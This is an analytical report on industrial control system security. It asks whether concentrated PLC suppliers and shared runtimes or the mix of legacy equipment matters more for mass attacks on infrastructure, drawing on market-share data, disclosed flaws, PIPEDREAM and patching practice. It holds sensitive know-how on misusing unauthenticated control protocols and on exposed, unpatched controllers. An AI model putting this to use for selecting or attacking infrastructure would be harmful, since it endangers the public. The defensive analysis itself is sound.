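# Shared software and old, mixed equipment in industry: which is the weakness and which the protection?

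## What do monoculture and legacy variety mean in industrial control?

Factories, power stations and waterworks depend on computers that monitor and run physical equipment. Engineers call these computers and their networks operational technology, or OT, to distinguish them from the office IT that handles email and accounts. A fairly small group of companies makes most of the controllers, and the screens and workstations around them mostly run Microsoft Windows. The plants are much less uniform, because owners keep control equipment for decades and extend it piece by piece. One site can hold machines of several makes and ages, some years behind on security updates and some not connected to any network.

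Security specialists disagree about whether the shared software or the variety of equipment matters more. Someone who learns to attack one plant may have learned to attack thousands that run the same software, but may have to start again at each plant if every one is a different mix of parts. The dispute is older than capable AI, but AI bears on it directly because any protection variety offers comes largely from making the attacker do tedious work.

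### From the tank to the office

To keep a water tank nearly full, a sensor can measure the level and send the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and switches motors, valves and pumps according to a stored program. The program compares the reading with a set point, the level the operators want, and starts or stops the pump. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this chain of sensor, controller and actuator (here the pump) a control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Loops run continuously, with cycles lasting from milliseconds to minutes, and sometimes one loop supplies the set point for another. Machine shops use a similar computer, the computer numerical control (CNC), to steer a mill or lathe.

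The pump runs automatically, and operators watch and adjust the process through a screen called a human-machine interface (HMI). To change the PLC's program, an engineer uses an engineering workstation, typically a Windows PC with the supplier's software for loading and altering the logic in the controllers. The same local network usually includes a historian, a database of past readings. It is often also connected to the office network so that managers can see production figures, and technicians or suppliers may have remote access for diagnosis and repair. NIST advises owners to put firewalls between the office and plant networks and to give staff separate accounts for each. Without those precautions, an intruder who steals an office password may need few further steps to reach the pump.

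An attacker can interfere at almost any point on this path, and the point they choose determines how much they must know. Wiping the HMI and the workstation may leave the pump running with nobody able to see or adjust it, and a cautious operator will then stop the process by hand. This is crude disruption, which means stopping, locking or wiping equipment without understanding the process it runs. Precise sabotage makes a process damage itself or its product, so the attacker must know what the tank feeds, how fast it fills and which alarms will sound.

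### Exploiting a flaw and misusing a function

A software flaw is a mistake that lets someone make a program do what its makers never intended. An exploit is the method, usually a piece of software, that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is the supplier's correction. A patch has no effect until the owner installs it, and NIST tells owners to test patches under field conditions first. Exploits tend to work only under specific conditions, and one that works on a certain controller may fail on the same controller with newer built-in software. The useful unit to count is therefore the platform, meaning one controller model with one version of its built-in software.

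Attackers often don't need a software flaw. Many plants still use Modbus (1979) and DNP3 (1993), which are protocols, or sets of rules for messages between machines. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) describes how such equipment by default accepts commands without checking who sent them, so a PLC will carry out any valid command to switch off a cooling pump. Because the equipment is working as designed, an ordinary patch has nothing to correct. The owner has to wait for a redesigned product or put a barrier in front of the old one.

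This weakness is very common. Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari (2023), in *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*, took apart 45 product families from ten large vendors and found at least one trivial vulnerability in every family, 53 in all. No system they examined used digital signatures to check where a new control program came from, and 78 percent lacked such signatures for their firmware, the built-in software. Two of the three authors worked for Forescout, which sells monitoring for this equipment, and they picked products common among its customers. Vendors contested some findings, and more than ten disputes stayed unresolved. But since all 45 families had a vulnerability, the weakness would probably still be common even if the sample was quite biased. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2022) issued advisories on the wider Forescout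 project, whose categories include insecure engineering protocols and harmful code that runs "via native functionality".

The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint warning with six other US bodies, describes intruders who used the manufacturers' own programming software to reach poorly configured PLCs over the internet. The targets included controllers from Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens. Each brand has its own engineering software, but the intruders used the same general approach across brands.

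### Monoculture and its opposite

Schneider and Lala (2009) define an IT monoculture as a population of computers in which a large fraction run the same software. The computers that run it share its flaws. The word comes from farming, and Rosenzweig (2021) gives an example in *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*. In 1970, more than 70 percent of American farmers grew the same high-yield variety of corn, which was vulnerable to a blight that destroyed more than 15 percent of the corn in North America.

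Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, applied the analogy to Microsoft Windows. The worms of the time, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, spread quickly because the next computer was likely to run the same software. The paper also explains that an identical spare protects against random breakdown but not against attack, because an attack that works on one machine also works on the other. A second identical PLC on a waterworks pump helps if a circuit burns out in the first, but not if an attacker exploits a flaw they share. Geer and colleagues proposed using more than one kind of machine.

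Their publisher was a trade association that had long campaigned against Microsoft. The biological analogy also has weaknesses because, unlike crops and blight, software can be patched and attackers choose their targets. Birman and Schneider (2009) argued in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that the conventional view "oversimplifies and misleads". Their analysis, which takes account of how attackers react, found a monoculture sensible if software automatically makes each copy slightly different internally. Rosenzweig attributes ordinary buyers' preference for uniformity to cost, since a single system is cheaper to buy, maintain and teach.

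Heterogeneity is the opposite condition, in which machines differ in maker, model, software version, configuration or the process they run. It is common in industry. Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, observed in *Homogeneous Infrastructure and Scalable Attacks* (2019) that two electrical substations belonging to the same company often differ in vendor, configuration and what the physical process requires of them.

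### The layers at which plants are alike

Whether two plants count as "the same" depends on the layer being compared. At least seven layers matter, and similarity at each one helps an attacker in a different way.

| Layer | Two plants are alike when | What carries over from one to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Brand | they buy from the same maker | familiarity with its engineering software |
| Model and version | they run the same platform | an exploit, often unchanged |
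| Shared component | their products, perhaps of rival brands, contain the same third-party software | a flaw in that component |
| Communication protocol | their controllers accept the same kind of message | misuse of legitimate commands |
| Windows and login system | their PCs and user accounts work the same way | ordinary office malware |
| Outside contractor and remote access | the same firm or the same access product serves both | possibly the way in |
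| Physical process | they have similar tanks, pumps, chemistry and limits | knowledge of how to do damage |

Controllers from different brands can share software at one layer and differ at another, so two plants using different brands may be vulnerable to the same attack but not to every attack. Phoenix Contact's controllers and Emerson's ControlWave controllers both use the ProConOS runtime, the component that carries out a PLC's stored program. Wetzels and colleagues reported a serious weakness in that runtime that affects both brands. However, engineers communicate with ControlWave controllers through Emerson's own protocol, so older flaws in the ProConOS protocols do not automatically apply to them.

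Owners often cannot tell whether their equipment shares software. Suppliers seldom publish a list of a product's components, and some rename or modify the runtime they license. Wetzels and colleagues found that a flaw catalogued in 2014 under Phoenix Contact was catalogued again in 2016 as if it affected only Yokogawa. An inventory that records only brand names will overstate how varied a plant's software is.

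Sites with identical controllers can also differ in the processes they run. Suppose two waterworks use the same PLC on the same software version, one to fill a rooftop tank and the other to dose chlorine. A method that halts one controller would halt the other too. But a changed set point that ruins the water at the chlorine-dosing site might only leave the tank half empty at the other.

### Old, different and disconnected

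People who say that old plants are hard to attack usually mean that the equipment is at once old, uncommon and hard for outsiders to reach. Legacy equipment is equipment still in use after its supplier has stopped, or nearly stopped, supporting it. The term describes only age and support, not how many other plants own the same equipment or whether an outsider can reach it. A thousand identical old controllers are a legacy monoculture. They share every flaw found since the patches ended, and they become more vulnerable over time.

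Old equipment can gain some protection from being rare. Wetzels and colleagues counted the operating systems inside the firmware they studied and found that none was dominant. VxWorks led with 22 percent, ahead of QNX and Linux, and many smaller vendors had chosen obscure or legacy systems. They concluded that this spread makes reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by examining it, more expensive and harder to scale. The benefit comes from the variety, so a plant full of new but assorted equipment would have it too.

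Reachability is a separate matter. A machine is isolated if it is on no outside network, connected if it is on a plant or company network, and exposed if anyone can reach it directly from the internet. Isolation protects even a perfect monoculture from remote attack, but old equipment is not always isolated. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) reports internet scans for 15 common industrial protocols that found many insecure devices with known vulnerabilities their owners had left unpatched for years. According to the paper, search tools now let attackers find similar devices and scale an attack across them. Using one such tool, Wetzels and colleagues found 2,924 exposed controllers from a single product family, Honeywell's Saia Burgess, including 954 in Italy. The count is rough, and a family covers more than one platform, but it shows that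 many industrial machines are neither unique nor isolated. When attackers struck water facilities in at least seven US states in 2026, they hit two related Rockwell controller series, according to The Munich Eye's *Multiple US States Report Cyberattacks Targeting Water Facilities*.

Attackers can also reach equipment that isn't connected to the internet. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* describes how a former employee used a laptop and a radio transmitter to take over a sewage system and release a million litres of sewage into parks and rivers. Engineers update some isolated controllers using memory cards and USB sticks, which may carry malware from an infected workstation.

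### The two claims

One claim is that concentration makes mass attack possible. CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025), written with eleven partner agencies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, warns that attackers "target specific OT products rather than specific organizations" because the same weaknesses turn up at many victims and across whole sectors. On this view, an attacker who has mastered a product can look for its owners and attack them in any order.

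The rival claim is that the mix of equipment prevents this. Lee called varied infrastructure "a sort of natural defense" against large-scale disruptive or destructive attacks. Attackers rehearse for the environment they expect, and practice on one substation transfers badly to another. DFRLab's *OT Cyber Policy* (2024) makes the more modest point that dissimilar systems and networks do not all carry the same risks. Lee does not expect the defence to last, because suppliers buy one another and settle on common technology under pressure from customers, while attackers build what they have learned into software that less experienced colleagues can use. Lee gives the example of the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electric grid, which supplied the knowledge behind the 2016 CRASHOVERRIDE malware.

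The two sides disagree mainly about how much work an attack takes at two stages. Platform effort is the work an attacker does once for each platform, however many plants use it. Site effort is the work the attacker must repeat at every plant, including getting in. Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL* gives some idea of platform effort. Its researchers needed between a day and two working weeks of one person's time to reverse engineer a single proprietary protocol, and five to six person-months for a complex system with several protocols. That is a modest amount of work for a state, even without AI. These figures cover studying the equipment but not getting into a plant, so they aren't enough to estimate the work needed to attack a hundred sites.

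The best evidence for the concentration claim would be a single prepared method that stopped many separately owned plants in a short time, with little adjustment between them, while similar plants without the shared product escaped. The best evidence for the claim about variety would be intruders who got into several plants but succeeded only where the equipment matched their tools, or who had to rebuild those tools for each site. A wave of crude shutdowns would be poor evidence that anyone could sabotage the same plants precisely. Sales figures for a shared product show how far an attack might reach, but not whether it would work. Variety would explain the absence of a mass attack, but so would isolation or a lack of attackers who wanted to try.

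## How few suppliers are there, and what do rival products share?

Five companies received 77 percent of the world's spending on PLCs in 2025, according to Global Market Insights' *Programmable Logic Controller (PLC) Market Size & Share 2026-2035* (2026). The report puts Siemens of Germany at 20.1 percent, Rockwell Automation of the United States at 19.2, Schneider Electric of France at 16.7, Mitsubishi Electric of Japan at 12.0 and the Swiss-Swedish group ABB at 9.0. Japan's Omron is in the remaining 23 percent, so it should have a smaller share than ABB.

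The supplier of these figures sells market forecasts, and other forecasters disagree with it about quite basic things.

### How far the estimates differ

ABI Research's *Traditional PLC Suppliers Under Fire from Automation Newcomers* lists a different top five: Siemens, Mitsubishi, Rockwell, Honeywell and ABB. It places Schneider among the smaller suppliers. Schneider could hardly be outside the top five with a sixth of world sales, so the two research firms are probably counting different products. ShareFair's *Global Programmable Logic Controller PLC Market Growth 2024 2030* gives Siemens, Rockwell and Mitsubishi a combined share of about 63 percent, compared with 51 percent in the Global Market Insights figures.

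The estimates also differ on which region is the largest market. Global Market Insights ranks North America first, with 36 percent of sales against 29 percent for Asia Pacific. GII's *Programmable Logic Controller (PLC) Market* ranks Asia Pacific first with 39 percent, as does ShareFair with 37 percent. The estimates of total market size for 2025 are closer, at $11.7 billion and $12.66 billion.

Chinese data offer a partial check, because the research firm MIR tracks automation sales there by product and maker. 观研报告网's *中国PLC行业发展现状分析与投资前景研究报告（2026-2033年）* (2026), from a Chinese seller of market reports, draws on MIR's numbers. Its 2024 sales figures for small, medium and large PLCs add up to 15.8 billion yuan, or roughly $2.2 billion, while Global Market Insights has only $1.35 billion for China in 2025. Siemens's share of the $2.2 billion works out at about $0.9 billion, more than a third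 of its worldwide PLC sales on the Global Market Insights figures. That is possible, but it leaves surprisingly little for Germany and the rest of Europe. The 20 percent for Siemens is probably too low, unless the definitions differ a great deal.

A few firms seem to dominate the market, but their exact shares are uncertain. A reasonable estimate is that the three largest makers have between half and two-thirds of world sales.

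### China, where the detail is better

The most detailed public tables come from *招股说明书* (2025), the share prospectus of the Chinese PLC maker 傲拓科技 (Aotuo Keji). It reproduces MIR's figures for 2023 and divides the market by the number of signals a controller can handle. Small PLCs handle fewer than 256 and typically run one machine. Medium and large ones coordinate whole production lines, power stations or waterworks. The table compares these shares of the Chinese market with worldwide shares from Global Market Insights. A dash means the maker has no separate entry.

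| Maker | World, all PLCs, 2025 (%) | China, medium and large, 2023 (%) | China, small, 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 20.1 | 54.4 | 38.8 |
| Rockwell | 19.2 | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| Schneider | 16.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Mitsubishi | 12.0 | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| ABB | 9.0 | – | – |
| Omron | – | 12.6 | 5.4 |
| Keyence | – | 5.3 | – |
| Inovance | – | – | 15.3 |
| Xinje | – | – | 7.5 |
| Delta | – | 1.4 | 5.6 |
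| Panasonic | – | – | 3.7 |
| All others | 23.0 | 5.1 | 10.8 |

Siemens had more than half of the Chinese market for larger controllers, the kind that run infrastructure. Chinese makers had 38.2 percent of sales of small controllers but only 5.9 percent of sales of larger ones. 傲拓科技 attributes the difference to risk. It says an hour's stoppage at a power station costs so much that buyers want a brand with a long record, while builders of textile or packaging machines mostly want a low price. The company makes larger controllers and was asking investors for money, so it had an interest in describing that market as hard to enter and ready to open to new suppliers.

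For 2024, 观研报告网 reports that Siemens had 42.3 percent of the market for larger controllers and Chinese brands had 19.2 percent. MIR or its users seem to have redrawn the categories, so the apparent tripling of the Chinese share in a year is almost certainly not real. The same page puts the Chinese share at 9.9 percent in 2021, while the prospectus puts it at 6.3. The page's growth rates also imply that the 2023 market for larger controllers was about 10.8 billion yuan, compared with 8.7 billion in the prospectus. Inovance's fall in small PLCs, from 15.3 percent to 6.3, probably has the same cause.

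*Global Automation*, a research note for the investment firm Bernstein (Huang, Liang and Wang, 2026), reports that Chinese makers took share quickly in 2021 and 2022 but have slowed since, as they ran short of easy customers. The equipment they have yet to win mostly needs high reliability, such as large PLCs in process plants, or is closely tied to the supplier's software. The note attributes Siemens's steady share to this software tie.

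### Measuring concentration

Economists summarise a set of market shares with the Herfindahl index. One squares each company's percentage share and adds the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. Since 2023 the US competition authorities have treated a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

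The squares of the five worldwide PLC shares from Global Market Insights are 404, 369, 279, 144 and 81, which add up to 1,277. Unnamed firms hold the other 23 percent, and none of them can be larger than ABB, which has 9 percent. They could therefore add at most 187, if two had 9 percent each and a third had 5. The index lies between about 1,280 and 1,460, which is moderate concentration. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here seven or eight.

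China looks very different from the world as a whole. Its 2023 market shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 3,310 for medium and large PLCs, equivalent to three equal firms, and about 1,950 for small ones, equivalent to five. World averages don't show this because Rockwell is strong in North America and weak in China, while Siemens is weak in North America and strong in the larger Chinese plants. An attacker targeting one country would face a narrower range of makers than the world figures suggest.

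Divided by 10,000, the index also gives the chance that two units of sales picked at random went to the same maker. That chance is about one in seven for the world and one in three for the larger controllers in China. But the index was designed to judge mergers, and a shared maker is only the first layer at which two plants can be alike. Nobody has published the equivalent calculation for installed controllers by model and software version, which would be a much better guide to the reach of an exploit.

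### Machine tools and robots

The computer numerical controls (CNC) that steer machine tools appear to come from fewer suppliers than PLCs do, though the evidence is old. Japan Industry News' *Japanese Machinery Industry* (2016) put the Japanese company Fanuc's share of the world CNC market at 50 to 60 percent, down from 65. Its best-known rivals are Siemens and Mitsubishi. Fanuc's share alone would put the Herfindahl index at 2,500 or more, however the others divided the rest. That share may have changed in the ten years since, and Chinese makers now offer CNC as well, but Fanuc could have lost much of its share and still lead.

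The robot market is more evenly spread among suppliers. The five largest makers have about half of the world market, according to ShareFair's *Global Industrial Robot Market Growth 2024 2030*, which names Fanuc, KUKA and ABB as the core manufacturers. China matters most here because it buys so many robots. The International Federation of Robotics, in *中国工厂机器人数量突破 200 万台，创世界纪录* (2025), counts 295,000 robots installed in Chinese factories during 2024, or 54 percent of the world total. ABI Research's *Chinese Industrial Robot Makers Challenge Giants* puts China at nearly 40 percent of shipments that year, and rounding can't explain the difference.

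Chinese makers' share of their home robot market rose from 47 percent in 2023 to 57 percent in 2024, the first year they outsold foreign makers there. No single firm replaced the foreign leaders. *Estun Robotics*, a profile by the consultancy ChoZan that cites MIR, ranks the Nanjing company Estun first in 2025 with 10.5 percent of the market. CCPIT Nanjing (2026), a local trade-promotion body, confirms the ranking but gives no percentage. If the market leader has 10.5 percent, the Herfindahl index can't be much above 1,000. Chinese factories therefore buy their robots from many companies, although they buy their larger PLCs mainly from one.

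### Sales are not machines in use

All these figures are shares of a year's sales, but an attacker can only attack machines that are running. Suppose plants keep a PLC for twenty years and buy the same number every year, so that one year's purchases are a twentieth of the machines in use. If a maker doubles its share of sales from 20 to 40 percent, its share of installed machines rises that year from 20 to 21 percent.

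Sales shares can also change while existing plants keep the same equipment. China's PLC market shrank by about 18.9 percent in 2024, and by 28.7 percent for medium and large controllers. 傲拓科技 explains that battery and solar-thermal producers, which mainly used imported controllers, had cut their spending. Chinese brands gained share as a result, without any existing factory having to replace a foreign controller.

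Most of the robots in Chinese factories are probably still foreign, even though most of the new ones are Chinese. IFR counts 2,027,000 robots at work there in 2024, of which Chinese makers supplied about 168,000 that year. If Chinese makers had also supplied 47 percent of all the older robots, their share of new robots in 2023, they would account for about 48 percent of the robots in use. Their true share is likely lower, since they had been gaining on foreign makers for years.

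Revenue is also a poor count of machines because it includes software and services. Global Market Insights estimates that hardware made up only $5.3 billion of the $11.7 billion PLC market, with software at $4.2 billion and services at $2.2 billion, so more than half of the money behind the 77 percent figure wasn't spent on controllers. Revenue share will overstate how widespread a firm's controllers are if it sells costly software subscriptions, and understate it if the firm sells cheap small controllers by the million.

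### One brand, many platforms

Equipment sold under one brand name may have little in common. Makers have bought one another's product lines, and MarketPublishers' *Global Programmable Logic Controller (PLC) Market 2025* still lists the older names beside the owners: Modicon under Schneider, GE Fanuc under Emerson, B&R under ABB. Controllers already in plants keep their old design after a takeover. Companies also develop incompatible generations of their own products. Siemens's S7-300 and S7-1500 families have different internal software, so they count as separate platforms.

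Even 傲拓科技, a small maker with 268 employees, also sells two ranges of controllers that cover much the same jobs. The general range mainly uses foreign processor designs, ARM and x86. The other is for customers who want no dependence on foreign suppliers, and uses Chinese processors, including Loongson and Phytium, with the company's own embedded operating system. A flaw in the processor or operating system of one range may not exist in the other, although an engineer would program both in the same way.

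That similarity in programming extends across the industry. An international standard, IEC 61131-3, defines the common languages for writing control logic, including a diagram language that resembles electrical wiring, so someone who can read the logic in one brand of controller can learn to read it in another fairly quickly. The standard doesn't make the software that runs the programs the same.

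Brand shares can also understate how alike the equipment is within one country or industry. Global Market Insights puts ABB's share of world PLC revenue at 9 percent, but also reports that ABB's AC500 controllers are used at more than 300 renewable-energy projects in India, with over 10 gigawatts of capacity. Those projects may run different versions, and some may have no outside connection, but they are still a cluster of similar equipment that a worldwide average does not show. Car makers create smaller clusters when they choose one controller family for body, battery and final assembly to save on training and testing.

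### The software beneath the brands

The supplier concentration that matters most to an attacker may be in the software inside controllers, for which no one records sales. Most controller makers license the runtime, the operating system or the software that handles network messages rather than write everything themselves.

CODESYS is the most widely licensed runtime. The German company that makes it also supplies the engineering software, so a manufacturer can build a controller around its own hardware and leave most of the programming software to CODESYS. In 2023, Microsoft's security researchers disclosed several serious flaws in version 3, which they estimated was used in about 1,000 types of device from more than 500 manufacturers, and in several million devices in all. The researchers worked with controllers from Schneider and the German firm WAGO. An intruder needed valid login details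 to use the flaws, a requirement that gives a well-run plant real protection but does little if the password has never been changed.

In 2019 the security company Armis disclosed eleven flaws in the networking software of VxWorks, the operating system that Wetzels and colleagues found most often in industrial firmware. Armis estimated that 200 million devices were affected. Wind River, which makes VxWorks, replied that the affected devices represented a small part of its customer base. Investigators then found the same flaws in equipment that didn't run VxWorks. The networking software had come from Interpeak, a Swedish company that had licensed it to makers of other operating systems before Wind River bought the company in 2006. Six more operating systems were potentially vulnerable as a result, although Interpeak no longer existed.

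Treck, a small American company, sells networking software for embedded devices. The Israeli firm JSOF reported 19 flaws in the software in 2020 and estimated that hundreds of millions of devices contained it. Affected makers included Schneider, Rockwell, Intel, HP and Caterpillar. JSOF spent months tracing who used the software, partly because a Japanese company had sold a version of it in Asia under another name.

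Nucleus, another such operating system, belongs to Siemens but also runs in other companies' products. In 2021 Forescout and the medical-security firm Medigate disclosed 13 flaws in its networking software. Nucleus was advertised as running in more than three billion devices. Forescout found about 5,500 vulnerable devices, from 16 makers, on the customer networks it could observe. The first number includes vast quantities of mobile-phone components and the second leaves out every plant that wasn't a customer, so they give only very loose limits on the number of exposed industrial machines.

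These counts measure how widely a component has spread, which is the most an attack could reach. An actual attack would reach fewer devices, because makers use different versions, switch features off, and compile the code for different processors. An exploit that takes over one product may only crash another or do nothing. A shared flaw spares the attacker much of the platform effort, because somebody has already found and explained the mistake, but the attacker still has to adapt the exploit to each product and get into each plant.

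When a shared component has a flaw, the company that wrote the code can issue a correction quickly, but each controller maker must then fit it into its own firmware, test it and release an update. Until then, attackers can read the public description of a flaw that plant owners can't patch.

Rival products may also share Windows, which is easy to identify because it keeps its own name. A plant with three makes of PLC may have three nearly identical Windows engineering workstations, and a single flaw can affect a great many such computers. In 2019 Microsoft corrected a flaw in its remote-access software that affected Windows 7 and older versions. The researcher Robert Graham then scanned the internet and found about 950,000 computers still vulnerable. These were computers of every sort, and only some can have been in plants. The worms that spread through Windows in 2017 could be written without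 any knowledge of controllers.

### The same controller under another name

Some makers sell another company's whole controller under their own label. In a 2023 warning about PLCs from the Israeli company Unitronics, which are common in small waterworks, the US government said the same devices might carry other manufacturers' names. An owner who searches an equipment list for "Unitronics" could miss them.

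Rebranding also makes the market shares less reliable, because a count by label can show two suppliers where an attacker would find one product. No public figure shows how much of the PLC market is rebranded. Rebranding is probably more common among small controllers sold inside complete machines, where the buyer chooses a pump station or a packaging line and may never learn who made its controller.

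### PIPEDREAM

In April 2022 the US government and several security companies described a set of attack tools that could work on controllers from more than one maker. Dragos, which Lee runs, called the set PIPEDREAM, and its rival Mandiant called it INCONTROLLER. As far as is known, the investigators found the tools before anyone had used them to cause damage. They judged that a state had probably paid for them.

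The tools covered certain Schneider and Omron controllers, and servers that use OPC UA, a communication standard meant to let equipment of different brands exchange data. They relied largely on functions the equipment was designed to offer. One part dealt with Windows computers. An operator could use the tools to look for suitable controllers, communicate with them and change how they worked.

The malware's reach came partly from components that brands share and partly from separate work on one maker's equipment. The Schneider controllers used the CODESYS runtime, so Dragos warned that the developers could adapt the Schneider part of the malware to products from hundreds of other makers. OPC UA is also designed to work across brands. But the developers had to study Omron's equipment separately and write a module for it, much as they would have done if there were no shared components.

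PIPEDREAM is good evidence that a well-funded group found it worthwhile to build attack tools for equipment from several makers at once. But its wider reach through CODESYS was an inference from the code, and no one has demonstrated it in a real plant. The tools also did not contain the knowledge of each process that precise sabotage requires.

### Controllers that run on ordinary servers

Makers have begun to separate the controller from its hardware. A software-based controller is a program that does the job of a PLC on a standard industrial PC or server, and one server can run many of them. ABI Research says these controllers appeal to factories because skilled staff are scarce, hardware prices are rising, factories can buy whatever computers are available, and the software makes AI easier to use.

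In its account, Siemens and Schneider lead this market. Two smaller PLC suppliers, Beckhoff of Germany and SUPCON of China, also have strong positions. Honeywell is committed to the approach, and ABB is catching up. Rockwell had no current flagship product but was preparing one. Mitsubishi is furthest behind. This ranking differs from that of the PLC market, so the change could shift sales among the large makers without adding many new ones.

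The shift to software-defined automation will take time. ABI Research expects the market for it to reach $4.7 billion by 2036, growing 22 percent a year. If that growth is counted from 2026, the market is now about $0.6 billion, a twentieth of Global Market Insights' figure for the PLC market. ABI Research's *Industrial Automation Hardware Market Size by Type* (2025) forecasts that sales of industrial PCs will grow 10.1 percent a year to 2035 and sales of PLC hardware 3.7 percent. PLC hardware sales would still be rising in 2035, and conventional controllers bought that year may be running in 2055.

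Plants that do make the change will probably become more alike in their underlying hardware and software. Conventional PLCs run assorted firmware, while standard servers mostly use the same few processor families and operating systems, which attackers know well from office IT. Some makers are also agreeing to share the control software itself. Schneider helped to found UniversalAutomation.Org, an association whose members build products around one common runtime, and CODESYS offers a server version of its own runtime.

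Robot makers are moving in a similar direction. IFR's *Editorial WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) describes them adopting open interfaces and common standards, which will make it easier for customers to combine brands. It gives the example of Fanuc's new R-50iA controller, which will accept programs in Python, a popular general programming language, and work with ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software. Products with a common interface still share less software than products with a common runtime, because they can accept the same commands and handle them with quite different code.

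However, ABI Research complains that every supplier means something different by "open". A Siemens virtual controller doesn't run Schneider's programs, and each plant will still have its own application. China also has a policy of replacing foreign control technology. An official plan of May 2024, which 傲拓科技 quotes in its prospectus, calls for the renewal of about 800,000 industrial operating systems, a category that includes PLCs, by 2027. If Chinese plants move to Chinese processors and software, they will have less in common with plants in Europe or America, and possibly more in common with each other.

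Putting many controllers on one server also makes them all depend on the same system within a single plant. An intruder who takes over that server may control every production line whose controllers run on it, whereas taking over one conventional PLC gives control of only the machines wired to it. The owner can limit this risk by dividing the controllers among several servers.

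## How old, unpatched and disconnected are working plants?

Machine tools in Italian metalworking factories were on average 14 years and 5 months old in 2019, the highest average since 1975. Ucimu, the Italian machine-tool makers' association, surveyed more than 2,000 firms with over 20 employees, and VareseNews' *L'età media delle macchine nell'industria metalmeccanica è la più alta degli ultimi* (2021) reports the results. Machines more than 20 years old made up 48 percent of the total, up from 27 percent in 2014. Firms had bought many new machines without scrapping the old ones, so the total grew by a fifth in five years and the machines' ages became more mixed.

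The true average age is probably higher than Ucimu's figure. Machines under five years old made up 16 percent of the total, which leaves 36 percent between five and 20. If ages were spread evenly within those two groups, the machines over 20 would have to average slightly under 20 to produce Ucimu's figure, which is impossible. Perhaps the survey counted every machine in the oldest group as 20 years old. Ucimu's members sell new machines, and its president used the results to ask for permanent tax credits, so it had little reason to understate the age.

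American factory equipment looks younger. Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Assessing U.S. Competitiveness in Durable Goods Manufacturing* (2025) uses official statistics to put the average age of equipment in durable-goods factories at 9.2 years in 2022 and 2023, the highest since 2011. But while the Italian survey counted machines, these statistics weight equipment by its current cost, so one new robot cell can count for more than a row of worn lathes.

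Neither average gives the age of the controllers. A mill's frame can outlast several controllers, and Ucimu suspects that some owners have fitted new controls to old machines. Recent attacks are indirect evidence that very old controllers are still running. In August 2026 five US agencies warned of attacks on Siemens controllers ranging from the S7-200, a 1990s design, to the current S7-1500, according to *Frequently asked questions about the active threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (scaveza, 2026). Critical manufacturing was among the sectors most affected.

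### Software past its support

Most figures on outdated software in plants come from companies that sell network monitoring and mainly have data on their own customers. CyberX, a security firm that Microsoft later bought, examined about 1,800 industrial networks in 2018 and 2019. It found Windows versions that Microsoft no longer supported, such as XP, at 62 percent of sites. Adding Windows 7, which was about to lose support, raised the share to 71 percent. A site was counted even if only one PC ran an outdated version. Windows 10 lost its regular support in October 2025, although Microsoft still updates some long-life editions made for industrial machines.

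Microsoft reported in 2023 that 78 percent of the industrial devices it monitored on customers' networks had known vulnerabilities. For 46 percent of devices the supplier no longer issued patches, and for 32 percent a patch existed but nobody had installed it. These figures don't show how long the available patches had gone uninstalled, and firm data on that delay are scarce. Customers who pay for monitoring probably take more care than other owners, so the share of vulnerable devices elsewhere may be larger.

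Two Japanese trade associations, JEMA and NECA, surveyed PLC users for *2025年度 プログラマブルコントローラ及びプログラマブル表示器の使用状況調査* (2026) but received only 47 replies. About 60 percent came from companies that build PLCs into machines for sale, and a third from companies that run them. Three respondents had security measures for their control systems, two of them in the car industry. Another 22 thought such measures unnecessary for now but expected to need them later. The sample is far too small to represent Japan, but it suggests that many engineers still consider security a future problem.

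When asked which measures they used or wanted, 68 percent of respondents chose PLCs with a security certificate. A certificate offers less reassurance than they may expect, because Forescout reported in its 2022 OT:ICEFALL study that 74 percent of the product families in which it found flaws already had some form of security certification.

### Why owners leave flaws in place

Patching an office computer usually means restarting it overnight, but many plants don't stop at night. A chemical works may shut down for maintenance only once in several years, so a patch that requires a restart has to wait until then. In *Architectural Security Weaknesses in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, Gonzalez, Alhenaki and Mirakhorli also note that operators cannot easily take down infrastructure in general for updates.

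Certification adds to the delay. After changing a control system, a drug manufacturer may have to show again that it makes the same product. A safety controller, which shuts equipment down before it becomes dangerous, may be approved only with certain firmware versions. Sometimes nobody can supply the patch, because the controller's maker has closed or the firm that built the machine no longer has the program.

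Owners of old equipment often prepare to keep it as it is. Of the 15 respondents in the Japanese survey who run PLCs in their own plants, 11 kept spares, so they can replace a failed controller with the same model. Leaving a machine unpatched may be sensible if it has no outside connection, since a patch would add little protection and might stop production. It becomes dangerous if somebody later connects the machine and nobody reconsiders whether to patch it.

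### A flaw with no full patch

The flaw catalogued as CVE-2021-22681 affects Rockwell's Logix controllers. Rockwell's engineering software uses a secret cryptographic key to prove to a controller that the software is genuine. The products protect this key poorly, and anyone who obtains it could pose as the software and change the controller's program without a password.

Researchers disclosed the flaw in February 2021, and Rockwell confirmed in March 2026 that attackers were exploiting it. Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* (2026) reports that Rockwell still has no patch that fully corrects it. Owners can instead separate the controllers from other networks, isolate the engineering workstations and turn on a more secure form of communication where the equipment supports it. Some controllers also have a physical switch that can only be turned by hand and blocks remote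 changes to the program when set to "Run".

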